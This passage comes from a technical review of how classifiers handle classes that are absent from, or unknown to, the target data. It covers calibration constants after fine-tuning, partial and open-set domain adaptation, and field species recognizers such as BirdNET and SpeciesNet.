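Without a correction, the model answers "castle" for both images. Adding 2.6 to the held-out logits makes both answers correct. Adding 3.0 still corrects the lighthouse, but the castle drawing now gets 5.0 for "lighthouse" and 4.8 for "castle", so the model misclassifies it. The constant therefore has to be large enough to correct images of held-out classes but small enough not to cause errors on images of fine-tuned classes.

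Mai and colleagues propose two ways to set the constant without images of held-out classes. One, the average logit gap, relies on their observation that, before fine-tuning, the wrong classes for an image have similar average logits whether they are later fine-tuned or held out. For each fine-tuning image, this method subtracts the average logit of the held-out classes from that of the wrong fine-tuned classes. The constant is the mean of these differences over all fine-tuning images.

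Pseudo cross-validation instead simulates the problem using the fine-tuning classes. It divides them into two groups, fine-tunes the original model on one, and treats the other as held out. Both groups have labelled images, so the method can search for the constant that balances accuracy on the two groups. It repeats this with three different divisions and applies the resulting constant to the model fine-tuned on all the available classes.

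For comparison, Mai and colleagues also tuned the constant on the test data for overall accuracy, which no real user could do. The averages for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were:

| Model | Fine-tuned classes | Held-out classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no correction | 81.3% | 3.5% | 43.3% |
| Average logit gap | 80.3% | 30.5% | 55.9% |
| Pseudo cross-validation | 60.1% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
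| Constant tuned on test data | 73.6% | 47.6% | 60.8% |
| Method of Tu and colleagues | 62.1% | 23.1% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuned with images of all classes | 72.4% | 69.8% | 71.1% |

Pseudo cross-validation gives higher accuracy on held-out classes than the test-tuned constant because it raises their logits further, but this also lowers accuracy more on the fine-tuned classes. The last row shows that even with the best constant, overall accuracy is 10 points lower than with training images for every class.

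Part of the recovery on ImageNet-R may come from the constant lifting the held-out classes above ImageNet's other 800 classes, which, as inferred earlier, Mai and colleagues left among the candidates. No constant can raise accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch above its masked accuracy of 55.2%, so an average of 54.0% over the two datasets requires at least about 53% on ImageNet-R. Yet the reported accuracy among ImageNet-R's held-out classes, which should also be an upper limit, is only 37.9%. The extra 800 classes would explain this discrepancy. ImageNet-Sketch and Office-Home have no such extra classes and give cleaner evidence.

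### The cost to the fine-tuned classes

In the table, accuracy on the fine-tuned classes falls by 1 point with the average logit gap, 8 with the test-tuned constant and 21 with pseudo cross-validation. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how often held-out classes appear in use. If accuracy within each group stays as measured, the average logit gap improves overall accuracy once about 4% of the images show held-out classes. Pseudo cross-validation does better than the average logit gap only once that share reaches about 46%. The test sets are split roughly equally between the two groups, which favours larger constants than would suit a user who rarely meets a held-out class.

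Part of the drop in accuracy on the fine-tuned classes after correction comes from removing an unfair advantage. The uncorrected model gets 81.3% on these classes partly because it rarely predicts a held-out class. The model trained on images of all classes, for which every class is a real candidate, gets only 72.4% on the same images.

The choice of summary measure can reverse a comparison. Work on generalized zero-shot learning often reports the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two groups, which is low when either accuracy is low. In *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning*, Changpinyo, Chao and colleagues (2018) recommend computing it after calibration, or using AUSUC. Computed from the averages of Mai and colleagues, the uncalibrated harmonic mean falls from 24% before fine-tuning to 7% after it, which makes fine-tuning look harmful. With the calibration constant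 tuned on test data, the fine-tuned model reaches 58%. AUSUC also improves with fine-tuning, from 0.08 to 0.44.

Tu and colleagues had found that freezing the last layer was crucial for uncorrected accuracy. Mai and colleagues, however, found that it lowered AUSUC, from 0.44 to 0.36 on the ImageNet sets and from 0.63 to 0.60 on Office-Home. They suspect that a model with a frozen last layer can favour the fine-tuned classes only by distorting its features, and that adding a constant cannot correct this distortion.

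### Where the correction falls short

Neither way of setting the constant is best on every benchmark. On Office-Home, pseudo cross-validation reaches 72.2% overall, close to the 72.7% of the test-tuned constant, while the average logit gap reaches only 65.0%. On VTAB, pseudo cross-validation overcorrects, lowering accuracy on the fine-tuned classes from 86.4% to 47.1%. Its overall accuracy is 57.4%, below the 62.8% without any correction, while the average logit gap reaches 66.8%. A user without held-out images cannot tell in advance which method will do better.

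The benefit also shrinks when the fine-tuning classes are few or all of one kind. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned on groups such as the 118 dog classes of ImageNet-Sketch and tested on all the other classes, including trucks and televisions. AUSUC still improved, but by less than when the fine-tuning classes were chosen at random. On Office-Home, gains were also smaller with very few fine-tuning classes.

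The choice of optimizer also matters. The results held across a wide range of settings with stochastic gradient descent, the basic method in these experiments. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, did noticeable damage when the learning rate or weight decay was poorly chosen, but performed about as well as stochastic gradient descent when these values were small enough.

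iWildCam is the clearest failure. In the experiment of Mai and colleagues, accuracy on held-out species fell from 25.9% to 0.6% with all candidates, and from 33.9% to 27.3% among the held-out species alone. No constant can lift the first figure above 27.3%, and reaching even that would mean giving up on the fine-tuned species entirely. AUSUC fell from 0.156 to 0.130. The fine-tuning images came from an earlier period than the test images, and Mai and colleagues found that pictures of the same species differed between the two periods, which they link to seasons and migration. Fine-tuning had adapted the model to conditions that no longer held.

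More recent work on CLIP suggests that the length of training matters too. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) found that during fine-tuning, a model's logits kept drifting from the original model's after accuracy on the training classes had levelled off. Accuracy on unseen classes declined in later epochs. The paper measures the drift of the logits as a whole, so it does not establish that a growing offset between training and unseen classes caused the decline.

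That paper uses "calibration" for the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. So does *M-PFT* (2026), which reports confidence and accuracy separately for training classes and new ones in CLIP and SigLIP. A model can be well calibrated in this sense and still be biased toward one group of classes. A common correction for confidence divides all of an image's logits by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. A model that answers "castle" for every lighthouse would still do so, but with less confidence.

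## Experiments that adapt a model to a target with different classes

The fine-tuned models in the previous section learned from labelled images of the new domain. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the model learns from labelled source images and unlabelled target images. Classes absent from the target then affect training as well as scoring, and masking them after training may not undo the harm.

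### How matching two domains creates errors

Domain-adversarial training (DANN), a widely used method, adds a small second network, the discriminator, that learns to predict from an image's features whether the image comes from the source or the target. The feature extractor learns to produce features that allow source images to be classified correctly but make the discriminator fail. If it does both, photographs and drawings have the same distribution of features, and a classifier trained on photographs should also work on drawings.

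This reasoning assumes that both domains contain the same classes. In partial domain adaptation the target has only some of the source classes, and the user does not know which. Suppose the source photographs show lighthouses, castles, water towers and radiators in equal numbers, while the target drawings show only lighthouses and castles. Features typical of water towers then occur only in the source, so the discriminator can use them to recognise source images. Training cannot easily remove this difference by moving the source water towers elsewhere in feature space, because the model is also trained to classify them correctly. The drawings have no labels, so training can instead shift some lighthouse drawings into the water towers' region with little penalty. This makes the domains harder for the discriminator to tell apart, but the classifier then labels those drawings "water tower".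 When adaptation makes a model worse, as it does here, the effect is called negative transfer.

The size of the loss under a perfect match is easy to work out. The predicted class h(z) depends only on the features z, so if the features have the same distribution in both domains, the predictions do too:

$$P_T\big(h(z) \in \text{absent}\big) = P_S\big(h(z) \in \text{absent}\big)$$

In the example, a classifier that labels the source correctly would assign half of the drawings to an absent class. The usual partial version of Office-Home keeps 25 of 65 classes in the target. If the source classes were equally common, a perfect match between source and target features would put 40/65, or 62%, of the target images in absent classes and cap unmasked accuracy at 38%. Masking those 40 classes afterwards would force the classifier to choose a present class for these images, but their features would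 already resemble those of an absent class.

PADA, an early method for partial adaptation, counters this by weighting the source classes. It averages the classifier's probabilities over all n target images:

$$w_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_c(x_i)$$

Source images from classes with low weights then count less in training the classifier and in matching the domains. Suppose the averages in the example are 0.40 for lighthouse, 0.35 for castle, 0.22 for water tower and 0.03 for radiator. The absent classes' share of the source falls from 50% to 25%. Most of that 25% belongs to water towers, because the classifier already confuses them with lighthouses. The weights therefore work best on absent classes that would do little harm without weighting.

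Other methods avoid matching the whole source dataset to the target. BA3US adds source images to each target batch so that the classes missing from the target appear on both sides. JUMBOT and MPOT use optimal transport, which pairs source and target images to minimize the total mismatch, but they allow some images to stay unpaired.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Papers on partial adaptation had reported average gains of up to 15 points over a model trained only on the source. In *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods*, Salvador, Fatras and colleagues (2022) found that many of these papers had used target labels, which a real user of the methods would not have, to choose hyperparameters (settings such as loss weights) or to decide when to stop training.

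They re-implemented six adaptation methods and a source-only baseline with the same ResNet-50, and trained 2,547 models in all. The targets were the partial version of Office-Home and 6 of the 12 classes in VisDA, which pairs synthetic with real images. Four of their selection rules need no target labels. These rules prefer high accuracy on source images, high accuracy on source images that resemble the target, confident predictions on the target (low entropy), or a target in which neighbouring images get the same class (soft neighbourhood density). The table gives the range of accuracies across these four rules, then the accuracy when 100 random target images or all of them have labels for choosing the model:

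| Method | Office-Home, no labels | 100 labels | All labels | VisDA, no labels | 100 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 59.6–60.7% | 60.3% | 61.9% | 55.0–55.2% | 58.2% | 59.5% |
| PADA | 52.7–63.1% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 32.3–56.8% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| BA3US | 62.3–75.4% | 75.2% | 76.0% | 51.1–65.6% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| JUMBOT | 61.3–74.6% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 59.9–77.7% | 83.5% | 84.0% |
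| MPOT | 46.9–66.2% | 73.1% | 77.3% | 61.6–78.4% | 86.7% | 87.0% |

MPOT beats the source-only model on Office-Home by 15 points when all the target labels are used for model selection, but by at most about 6 points when none are. With the worst label-free selection rule, it does much worse than the source-only model. JUMBOT with soft neighbourhood density was the only label-free combination of method and selection rule that did reasonably well on both datasets. The "all labels" figures are also optimistic, because the same labels were used to choose the model and to score it.

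Selecting a model by its confidence is especially risky when some classes are absent from the target. Entropy is equally low whether a model is sure that a drawing shows a lighthouse or just as sure that it shows a water tower. A selection rule could also favour a training run that had failed outright. On one VisDA task, soft neighbourhood density picked a BA3US model with 1.1% accuracy. Discarding runs with poor source accuracy raised the selected model's accuracy to 38.8%.

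Salvador and colleagues recommend labelling at least 100 random target images. In 11 of their 14 comparisons, this came within 1.6 points of using every label, though MPOT on Office-Home still lost 4 points. Those labels also weaken the premise that the user doesn't know which classes are absent. If 25 classes are equally common, each has only a 1.7% chance of not appearing among 100 random images. A user with these labels therefore nearly knows the mask, at least when no class is rare.

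Even with all target labels, accuracy on a single task varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 8.4 points, so a gain of a few points from one run is weak evidence.

### When the missing classes return

A class may be missing from the adaptation data only because it has not occurred yet. A newly installed machine produces plenty of healthy-state data, but its operator cannot wait for every possible fault before adapting the model. Wang, Michau and Fink (2020) tested this case in *Missing-Class-Robust Domain Adaptation by Unilateral Alignment for Fault Diagnosis* by removing classes from the unlabelled target data during adaptation, then evaluating the model on all classes.

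Their first experiment moved from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to MNIST-M, which places the digits on patches of colour photographs. A source-only model scored 57.5%:

| Digits missing during adaptation | DANN | DANN with anchored source features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| 5 of 10 | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| 7 of 10 | 72.8% | 74.7% |
| 8 of 10 | 54.7% | 74.1% |
| 9 of 10 | 27.0% | 73.0% |

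DANN still worked with seven digits missing from the target data but failed with nine missing, when it scored 30 points lower than a model without adaptation. The anchored version first trains a network on the source alone and freezes it. During adaptation, a second network must keep its source features close to the frozen ones, so the target features move towards the source features instead of both moving to a new common space. This preserves the relationships between all ten digits, including those missing from the target data.

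The source-only model trained for 10 passes over the data and the adapted models for 50, so the difference between them may partly reflect training length. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two versions of DANN.

If the adaptation data lacks nine of the ten digits, a mask based on that data would leave the classifier only one possible answer, and its accuracy on all ten digits would be about 10%. Class weighting has a milder version of the same risk, because it reduces the influence of classes that will return at test time.

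The effect was far smaller on real machine data. Wang and colleagues used vibration recordings of bearings in ten conditions, one healthy and nine faulty, and adapted between four levels of load with eight conditions missing. Average accuracy was 95.0% without adaptation, 95.3% with DANN and 96.6% with anchoring. The change of load had barely reduced the source-only model's accuracy, so adaptation could improve it only slightly. DANN still did worse than no adaptation on 5 of the 12 tasks.

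### Masking before or after test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation has no source images to match with the target images. The model learns from its own predictions, so when it predicts a class that is absent from the target, that error can influence what it learns next.

Rusak and colleagues compare two kinds of loss for this. Pseudo-labelling treats the model's top class as if it were the true label. Entropy minimization makes each prediction more confident:

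$$\ell_{\text{pseudo}} = -\log p_{\hat{y}}(x) \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_{c \in B} p_c(x)\log p_c(x)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the top class and B the list of candidates during adaptation. Take the lighthouse drawing from earlier, with logits of 3.0 for lighthouse, 2.1 for castle, 3.4 for water tower and 0.2 for radiator. The derivatives of the losses give the direction in which one training step pushes each logit:

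| Loss | Candidates during adaptation | Lighthouse | Castle | Water tower | Radiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-label | all four | −0.34 | −0.14 | +0.50 | −0.02 |
| Pseudo-label | present classes | +0.29 | −0.29 | masked | masked |
| Entropy | all four | −0.01 | −0.13 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Entropy | present classes | +0.18 | −0.18 | masked | masked |

Without a mask, the pseudo-label is "water tower", and training on it lowers the lighthouse logit more than the castle logit. Masking only at scoring works only if lighthouse stays ahead of castle, and this training step shrinks that lead. A mask applied before adaptation makes "lighthouse" the pseudo-label and widens the lead. Entropy minimization does less harm here because it lowers castle more than lighthouse even without a mask, but its largest effect is still to raise the water tower logit. In a real network the images share parameters,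 so training on one drawing also changes the logits of others.

Masking first is not always safer. If the drawing showed a castle, the mask would still make "lighthouse" the pseudo-label, and the model would learn a different error. Masking first also requires knowing in advance which classes the target contains, and a class masked by mistake can never become a pseudo-label.

To limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels, Rusak and colleagues use a loss that multiplies each update by $p_{\hat{y}}^{\,q}$, where q lies between 0 and 1. Uncertain labels count for less, but a confident "water tower" label keeps nearly its full weight. ResNet-50's 9.7-point gain on ImageNet-R, mentioned earlier, came from this loss. Entropy minimization gained 7.7 points, so adaptation can help even when most classes are absent. Their formulas don't mask absent classes, and they tuned the settings on distorted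 ImageNet photographs, which cover every class. Their results therefore don't show how much masking first would add. A direct test would adapt one copy of the model with all 1,000 classes as candidates and another with only the 200 present classes, then score both on the same 200.

### Averages over known and unknown classes

Open-set domain adaptation deals with the reverse problem, a target that contains unknown classes. The model should label images of the known classes and reject the rest. Let K be the number of known classes, a their average accuracy (counting a rejected image as an error), and u the share of unknown images that the model rejects. A plain average treats "unknown" as one more class, while HOS takes the harmonic mean of the two parts:

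$$\text{class average} = \frac{K a + u}{K+1} \qquad\qquad \text{HOS} = \frac{2\,a\,u}{a+u}$$

Open-set accuracy, in the sense used here, is a form of accuracy with rejection. It is the share of all test images that the model handles correctly at a rejection threshold t:

$$\text{OSA}(t) = \frac{\text{known images accepted and labelled correctly} + \text{unknown images rejected}}{\text{all images}}$$

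Suppose two models face ten known classes with 100 images each and 250 unknown images:

| | Known classes correct | Unknown images rejected | Class average | HOS | Open-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0% | 81.8% | 0% | 72.0% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 79.1% | 74.7% | 78.0% |

Model A never rejects an image, yet it has the higher class average because "unknown" is only one of eleven classes. Its HOS is zero, since HOS is the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and accuracy on unknown images. Open-set accuracy depends on how common unknown images are. With 50 of them instead of 250, model A would lead by 85.7% to 79.5%.

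A target can have both absent and unknown classes, in which case the effect of masking the absent classes depends on the rejection score. If the model rejects images whose highest logit is below a fixed threshold, masking can't lower open-set accuracy, because a correct answer keeps its logit and the highest logit of an unknown image can only fall or stay the same. If the model uses softmax probabilities instead, masking can lower it. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, the model rejects an unknown image with probabilities of 0.40 for lighthouse, 0.15 for castle and 0.45 for the absent classes together. Masking raises the probability of lighthouse to 0.73, so the model accepts the image.

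### Fixing the threshold beforehand

Picking the best threshold on the test set requires labels that users don't have. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore proposed operational open-set accuracy in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*. The tester sets the threshold on validation data and keeps it fixed for the test. The validation data combine known images with a surrogate set of unknown ones. Measures that average over all thresholds avoid this choice, but Cruz and colleagues point out that they don't give users a threshold to work with.

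The surrogate set can decide the result. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, tested ImageNet classifiers on 10,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs at a time, with 10,000 pictures of plants as unknowns. For ResNet-50, two surrogate sets gave these operational accuracies:

| Rejection score | Threshold set with OpenImage-O | Threshold set with ImageNet-21K-P Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 74.5% | 70.2% |
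| PostMax | 76.2% | 57.1% |
| COSTARR | 80.4% | 71.8% |

PostMax divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector, and COSTARR combines the logit with the image's similarity to typical members of the predicted class. Both columns use the same network and test images, yet PostMax falls from second place to last. Half of the test images are from unknown classes, so a system that rejected every image would score 50%, only 7 points less than PostMax in the last column.

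Part of the difference may come from faulty surrogates. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an analysis that found the 21K-P sets overlap with ImageNet's classes by over 40%, so some of the "unknown" images used to set the threshold probably belonged to known classes. The test images of known classes were ordinary photographs. Under domain shift, images of these classes would probably score lower, and a threshold set on photographs would reject more of them.

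### New classes and changed old ones

Garg and colleagues call open-set adaptation ill-posed in general, because an unfamiliar image could belong to a new class or be an unusual example of an old one. They showed that the task becomes solvable if the known classes keep their appearance and each has some images that could not belong to any other class. In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) proved that the second condition is not enough when the known classes can also change, which they call background shift. For any algorithm, some cases meet this condition and allow a perfect classifier, yet the algorithm's expected error on them is at least 50%.

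The paper's own method, CoLOR, relies on stronger assumptions. New images must be separable from known ones, and every kind of known image in the target must also be possible in the source. CoLOR trains several detectors, each required to flag a different share of the target as new while flagging as few source images as possible. Among the detectors that flag less than 1% of the source, it keeps the one that flags the most target images.

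They tested it on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, with indoor scenes as known classes and one outdoor scene at a time as the unknown class, about 7% of the target. To create background shift, they changed the mix of subtypes within the known classes. Average precision measures how well a method ranks new images above known ones, and a random ranking would score about 0.07. The open-set classification rate also requires correct labels for the known images, and averages over thresholds. With ResNet-50 features, the scores without and with the shift were:

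| Method | Average precision | Open-set classification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 1.00 → 0.54 | 0.99 → 0.68 |
| BODA | 0.24 → 0.45 | 0.93 → 0.55 |
| PULSE (Garg and colleagues) | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.78 → 0.65 |
| CoLOR | 0.99 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.81 |

The discriminator learns to separate source from target images. Without background shift, only the new class distinguishes them, and it does so perfectly. With the shift, known images of subtypes that have become more common also look like target images. BODA, an adversarial method, is an exception to the general decline because its average precision rose, although its classification rate fell.

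CoLOR's advantage was smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-100 its open-set classification rate was 0.59, slightly below PULSE's 0.62, and on Amazon product reviews it tied with two other methods at 0.56. Better features also reduced the problem. When Chaudhari and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a large CLIP image network, a classifier trained only on source data correctly labelled 97% of the SUN397 images from known classes, up from 72%.

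These shifts changed the mix of photographs within each class but not their style. Drawings are a harder case for the theory, which assumes that every kind of known target image could also occur in the source. If the source contains only photographs, drawings violate that assumption.

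## Evidence from species recognition in the field

A wildlife camera or microphone stays in one place, so its owner knows where each picture or recording was made and can use that location to build a mask before anyone labels the data. In most of the tests described so far, the list of present classes came from the test labels instead.

Species recognizers also have far more labels than apply at any one site. BirdNET, a widely used program that identifies birds by sound, covers over 6,500 species (Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues, *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring*, 2025). SpeciesNet, which classifies camera-trap photographs, has more than 2,000 labels. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) lists 40 cameras from one collection that each photographed only 6 to 12 classes.

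### Training on all species or on one region's

The largest public test of this kind is for birds. *BirdSet* (Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues, 2024) has about 528,000 training recordings of 9,734 species from Xeno-Canto, a website where volunteers share bird sounds. A volunteer usually points a directional microphone at one bird. The eight evaluation sets are soundscapes, recordings from fixed microphones that pick up everything around them, including wind, insects and several birds at once. They come from places such as the Peruvian Amazon, Hawaii and the Sierra Nevada, and experts marked which species call in each five-second segment. Each set contains between 21 and 132 species, so about 99% or more of the training species are absent from it.

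Rauch and colleagues trained each type of network in three ways: on all 9,734 species, on the 409 that occur in the evaluation sets, and on the species of a single region. Before scoring, they removed the logits of species that do not occur in the test data.

They used two main measures. Top-1 accuracy is the share of segments in which the highest-scoring species is one of those calling. Class mean average precision (cmAP) measures how well the model ranks segments that contain a species above those that don't, averaged over species. One site served to choose among versions of the models, and the averages over the other seven are:

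| Network | cmAP, all species | cmAP, 409 species | cmAP, one region | Top-1, all species | Top-1, 409 species | Top-1, one region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| EfficientNet | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 53% | 57% | 54% |
| AST | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 49% | 49% | 48% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 50% | 46% | 44% |

These averages come from the scores for each site. BirdSet's own summary differs for some models. For example, its top-1 accuracy of 57% for ConvNext trained on 409 species matches the average of the site scores only if the eighth site is included.

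For the two convolutional networks, ConvNext and EfficientNet, training on only one region's species gives nearly the same top-1 accuracy as training on all species and then masking those from outside the region. The two transformers, AST and Wav2Vec 2.0, do better when trained on all species, perhaps because they need more data. Small differences are weak evidence, since top-1 accuracy at a single site varied between training runs with a standard deviation of up to 9 points.

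Every top-1 figure in the table is a masked accuracy, so the table doesn't contain a masking gap. It compares masking a global model with training a regional one, and for these networks masking loses at most about 2 points of top-1 accuracy. The mask also excludes more species than a real user's would, because a regional checklist includes birds that never called near the microphone.

### Why ranking scores ignore the mask

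The mask affects top-1 accuracy but not cmAP. BirdSet's models have a separate yes-or-no output for each species, so the score for "robin" does not depend on which other species are on the list. Suppose a model gives these invented scores to three segments from a site without nightingales:

| Segment | Bird calling | Robin | Blackbird | Nightingale (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robin | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
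| 2 | blackbird | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | robin | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Average precision for robins uses only the robin column, which ranks the segments in the order 1, 2, 3. At each segment that contains a robin, it takes the share of segments up to that point that contain one. That share is 1/1 at segment 1 and 2/3 at segment 3, for an average of 0.83. Deleting the nightingale column does not change this result. Top-1 accuracy, however, compares scores across each row. Without a mask, the top answer for segment 1 is "nightingale", which is wrong. The mask corrects it and raises the number of right answers from two to all three.

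The same holds for AUROC, another common measure. It is the chance that a random segment with the species scores higher than a random segment without it. In the example, segment 1 scores higher than segment 2 for robins but segment 3 does not, so the AUROC for robins is 0.5 with or without the nightingale column. No segment contains an absent species, so the average over species leaves it out anyway.

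With a softmax, masking a class can change how segments rank for another species, because the softmax divides each segment's exponentiated logits by a different total. Suppose two segments have robin logits of 2.0 and 1.5, and both have a blackbird logit of zero. If the nightingale logit is 3.0 in the first and zero in the second, the probability of robin is 0.26 in the first and 0.69 in the second. Masking nightingale changes these probabilities to 0.88 and 0.82, which reverses the order of the segments.

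cmAP therefore does not measure how often an absent species would get the highest score. Two programs that report one name per segment could have the same cmAP even if one names absent species far more often than the other.

This also matters for newer results. In *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025), Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues trained Bird-MAE, a network that first learns by filling in hidden patches of spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. They then fine-tuned it on the species of each region. They compared it with Perch, a Google model trained on Xeno-Canto, whose logits they masked to the same species. Mean average precision at four of the sites was:

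| Site | Perch, masked | Audio-MAE, fine-tuned | Bird-MAE, fine-tuned | Bird-MAE, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 18.8% | 21.3% | 34.6% | 31.4% |
| Sapsucker Woods, New York | 28.1% | 26.9% | 40.8% | 37.7% |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 39.1% | 29.8% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| Sierra Nevada | 29.5% | 22.4% | 33.8% | 30.0% |

Bird-MAE's lead over Perch, between 2 and 16 points, doesn't by itself show that regional training is better than masking, because Bird-MAE is also a much larger network with a different kind of pre-training. Audio-MAE, a smaller network pre-trained on general sounds, had the same regional fine-tuning and still did worse than Perch at three of these four sites. For the last column, the researchers froze Bird-MAE and trained only a small final layer on the region's species, which kept most of the gain. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from what the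 network learned about bird sounds in general.

### Absent species and changed sounds

Moving from Xeno-Canto to a soundscape changes both which species occur and how they sound. Hamer, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *BIRB*, a benchmark for finding bird calls in long recordings, separated the two. They trained models on part of Xeno-Canto and tested them on three sets:

1. other Xeno-Canto recordings with the same mix of species as the training data
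2. Xeno-Canto recordings with the mix of species found in a set of Pennsylvania soundscapes
3. the Pennsylvania soundscapes themselves

Only the mix of species changes between the first and second sets, so the difference in scores measures label shift. The second and third sets have the same mix but different recording conditions. The difference in scores was larger between these two sets, so the change in recording conditions lowered scores more than the change in species mix.

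Hamer and colleagues show this result as curves rather than numbers, but another of their comparisons gives a rough idea of its size. One of their better models searched for species using 16 example calls of each. Its AUROC for New York birds fell from 0.87 on Xeno-Canto recordings to 0.75 on soundscapes, and for Hawaiian birds it fell from 0.93 to 0.77. Differences in sound may not explain all of these drops, since the two kinds of recording can also differ in their mix of species and the quality of their labels.

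The loss varied widely between species, which the average does not show. For the American goldfinch, the change in sound accounted for nearly all of the loss, while the black-and-white warbler also lost a good deal from the change in species. The chestnut-sided warbler lost almost nothing from either.

This experiment measures AUROC within each species, which does not change when an absent species outscores the true one, so the results do not show that absent species matter little. Label shift can affect this measure only by changing which other recordings a species' recordings are ranked against. For example, a goldfinch recording has to outrank recordings of other Pennsylvania birds instead of birds from all over the world. The experiment therefore shows that changed sounds make species harder to detect, but it does not measure how much top-1 accuracy a location mask would recover.

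### Species lists in BirdNET

BirdNET can limit its answers to species reported near a site in eBird, a public database of birdwatchers' sightings. Field studies use this option routinely. Schuster, Walston and Little (2024), in *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities*, used weekly eBird lists for the centre of their study area in Nebraska. *A bird species occurrence dataset from passive audio recordings*, a study of Gothenburg, instead used a custom list with a version of BirdNET that covers 6,522 species. One cannot tell from either choice alone how much the list helped.

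Fairbairn and colleagues measured part of the effect using 930 minutes of sound they recorded from a roof in Munich. Two of them identified every bird they could hear or see in the spectrograms, 23 species in all. The team then ran BirdNET with many combinations of settings and compared its species lists with the two experts' list. Their main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported species that the experts also found) and recall (the share of the experts' species that BirdNET reported).

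Adding the week of the year to the filter, so that it removes birds unlikely to be there in that season, raised the average F1 from 0.47 to 0.57. The best F1 of any combination of settings rose less, from 0.79 to 0.84. The study did not vary location, so these gains measure the value of knowing the season, and the full effect of the filter could be larger.

Even with the week included, BirdNET's default settings produced a list of 93 species, including all 23 that the experts had found and 70 that they had not. Long recordings make false entries more likely, because a single false detection puts a species on the list. BirdNET analyses three seconds at a time, so 930 minutes contain 18,600 segments. If BirdNET wrongly detects an absent species in one of every 10,000 segments, and the errors are independent, that species has an 84% chance of appearing on the list.

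A stricter confidence threshold did more than the seasonal filter. The best settings for the full recording period included the week of the year and ignored detections with confidence below 0.8. They reduced the list to 20 species, 18 of which the experts had also found, but missed five others that the experts had found. A threshold can also remove false detections of species that are present, which a mask cannot do. Robins, for example, live in Munich, and with default settings BirdNET reported 2,890 robin calls where the experts had counted 527.

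### SpeciesNet's country filter

SpeciesNet filters its answers by the country where the photograph was taken. If it is unsure of the species, it can answer with a genus, a family or just "animal". Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested it on 31,131 photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, with the filter set to the right country. He compared it with DeepFaune-SSA, a model for 33 African species and groups, and with two detectors trained on the same regional data:

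| Model | Labels | Correct species | Animal found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 33 | 90.1% | 98.4% |
| SpeciesNet, country filter on | more than 2,000 | 53.0% | 97.7% |
| YOLOv10x | 34, plus person and vehicle | 55.6% | 76.6% |
| YOLO26x | 34, plus person and vehicle | 54.7% | 75.5% |

SpeciesNet rarely named the wrong species. It gave a species-level answer for 57% of the photographs, and 93.6% of those answers were correct. For another 31.7%, it gave a correct but broader label, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo. Fergus counted these broader labels as errors because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. A user who only wanted to sort photographs by family might count the family-level labels as correct.

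The filter did not stop every impossible answer. The broader label was wrong in 7.8% of the photographs. For example, SpeciesNet assigned an African antelope to the deer family, although deer are not native to any of the three countries. Perhaps the filter rejects a deer species but still lets the program fall back on the family. A mask like the one described earlier would instead choose the best-scoring species that remains.

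The 37-point difference between SpeciesNet and DeepFaune-SSA is not a masking gap, because the models differ in training data and design, and SpeciesNet ran only with its filter on. A short list is also not enough for high accuracy, since the two YOLO detectors have almost the same list as DeepFaune-SSA but failed to find the animal in about a quarter of the photographs.

DeepFaune-SSA also makes some absent-class errors. Seven of its 33 classes do not occur in the test photographs, including the giant pangolin and the bongo, a forest antelope. It labelled 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 elands as bongos. These errors make up about 0.5% of all the photographs, so masking those two classes could raise accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. A country filter might not remove the bongo class, since Kenya has bongos on Mount Kenya. Removing it for a camera in the Maasai Mara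 would require a species list for that site.

### Species missing from the list

A list based on past sightings can exclude a species that is present. A classifier that must choose one label will then identify the animal as another species, while a model with a yes-or-no output per species may report nothing. Either error is most serious when the purpose is to find something unexpected, as in the early detection of invasive species, which Hamer and colleagues name as one use of sound monitoring.

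In Munich, BirdNET reported all 23 species that the experts had found with its default settings, so the seasonal filter did not exclude any of them. But most birds on a city roof are common, and the result may not hold for rare visitors.

The same study also found that the experts had missed the song thrush in their original labels. BirdNET detected it 14 times under the best settings, and when the experts listened again to those detections, all 14 were correct. A mask based on the original labels would have deleted these detections, whereas the eBird filter kept them.

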